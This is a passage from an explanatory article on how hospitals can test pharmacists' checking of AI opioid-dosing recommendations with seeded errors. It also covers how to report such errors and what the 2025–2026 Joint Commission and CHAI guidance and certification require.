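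- The errors come from the hospital's own override log and incident reports, such as an oral dose in an intravenous order.
- Most of the cases are correct, and the participants don't know how many errors to expect.
- The tester also counts correct doses that participants reject, since someone who rejects everything would find every error.
- The participants include night staff and recently qualified staff, with the interruptions they would normally face.

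The result needs a margin of uncertainty, even if it is perfect. If checkers miss a share *m* of errors, the chance that they miss none of *n* seeded errors is

(1 − *m*)ⁿ

If a check's true miss rate is 1%, its chance of catching all 300 errors in a test is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. That is just under the 5% cutoff of the usual 95% standard, so even a perfect score can't rule out a miss rate slightly below 1%.

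| Seeded errors, none missed | Highest miss rate the test can't rule out |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of errors gives a quick approximation. The calculation treats every error as an independent test, but results from the same pharmacist tend to be similar, so 300 errors given to ten pharmacists are weaker evidence than they appear to be in the table. The result also applies only to the kinds of errors tested, so catching every wrong vial is little evidence that pharmacists would catch wrong doses.

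Checkers will usually miss some errors. If they miss 7 of 30, the measured miss rate is 23%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 42%. Comparing two procedures takes many more errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement like the one in the 2026 trial, from about 66% to 78% of errors found, a hospital would need roughly 220 seeded errors for each procedure. A single ward can't easily run that many, but several hospitals could share a set of cases and pool their results.

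Software checks are easier to test than human ones. A hospital can run thousands of orders containing deliberate errors through a test copy of the software overnight and repeat the run after every update. It should withhold some of the test cases from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the product to pass them.

### Reporting incidents and the Joint Commission's guidance

One hospital may see a particular fault only once or twice a year, so it helps if hospitals report faults to a common body. A 2 mg recommendation that the pharmacist stops is worth reporting even though the patient is unharmed, because another hospital's pharmacist may miss it. Incident reports can show that several sites share a fault, but nobody can calculate an error rate from them without knowing how many incidents went unreported and how many recommendations the software made.

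ECRI, a US patient safety nonprofit, has begun to collect reports of this kind. It opened its existing problem-reporting network to AI-related risks in August 2026 (Taylor, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, 2026). In November, ECRI said it would work with the FDA to track how AI medical devices perform in hospitals (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). It is still looking for US hospitals to help develop the method.

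The main US guidance for hospitals is *Guidance on The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). It recommends monitoring tools in proportion to their risk, with more frequent checks for tools that inform or drive clinical decisions than for tools that handle paperwork. By that standard, software that recommends opioid doses should be among the tools hospitals check most often. The guidance also recommends that hospitals test tools regularly, for example by comparing their output with known values, and agree with vendors on how each will tell the other about updates and faults.

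The guidance treats unsafe recommendations as patient safety events, including near misses. Hospitals should record them in their usual incident system and, where appropriate, send details without patients' names to a patient safety organisation. If the tool is a regulated device, they should also use the FDA's reporting channels. The reporting is voluntary and "blinded", so the outside body can share the lesson without naming the hospital. This should encourage reports, but it also prevents patients from using them to compare hospitals.

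*New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary, notes that compliance will require monitoring dashboards, incident reporting and documentation, much like hospitals' existing safety programmes. This similarity should make the guidance easier to adopt. But the guidance concentrates on how the AI tool performs and sets no sample sizes or error limits, so a hospital could follow it closely and still never measure how many wrong doses its pharmacists catch.

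In June 2026 the Joint Commission turned the guidance into a voluntary certification. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists its five areas: governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. A few days earlier, CHAI had released playbooks to help organisations meet the standards. In *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026), Joint Commission leaders said the programme should work for small rural clinics as well as large health systems. Hackensack Meridian Health was the first organisation to earn the certification, according to a 4 August report by Hughes (2026), *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*.

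The programme doesn't certify individual products, so a hospital's certificate is not evidence that its dosing software is accurate. A buyer or board member could ask a certified hospital when it last reviewed accepted recommendations, how many deliberately planted errors its checkers missed, and what it changed as a result.

ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, adds that hospitals should decide before they buy a device who can take it offline if it fails. For the hydromorphone software, that has to include someone on duty at night. If a pharmacist finds two oral doses in intravenous orders at 3 a.m., the pharmacist should be able to switch off opioid recommendations at once, and the safety team can decide in the morning whether to turn them back on.
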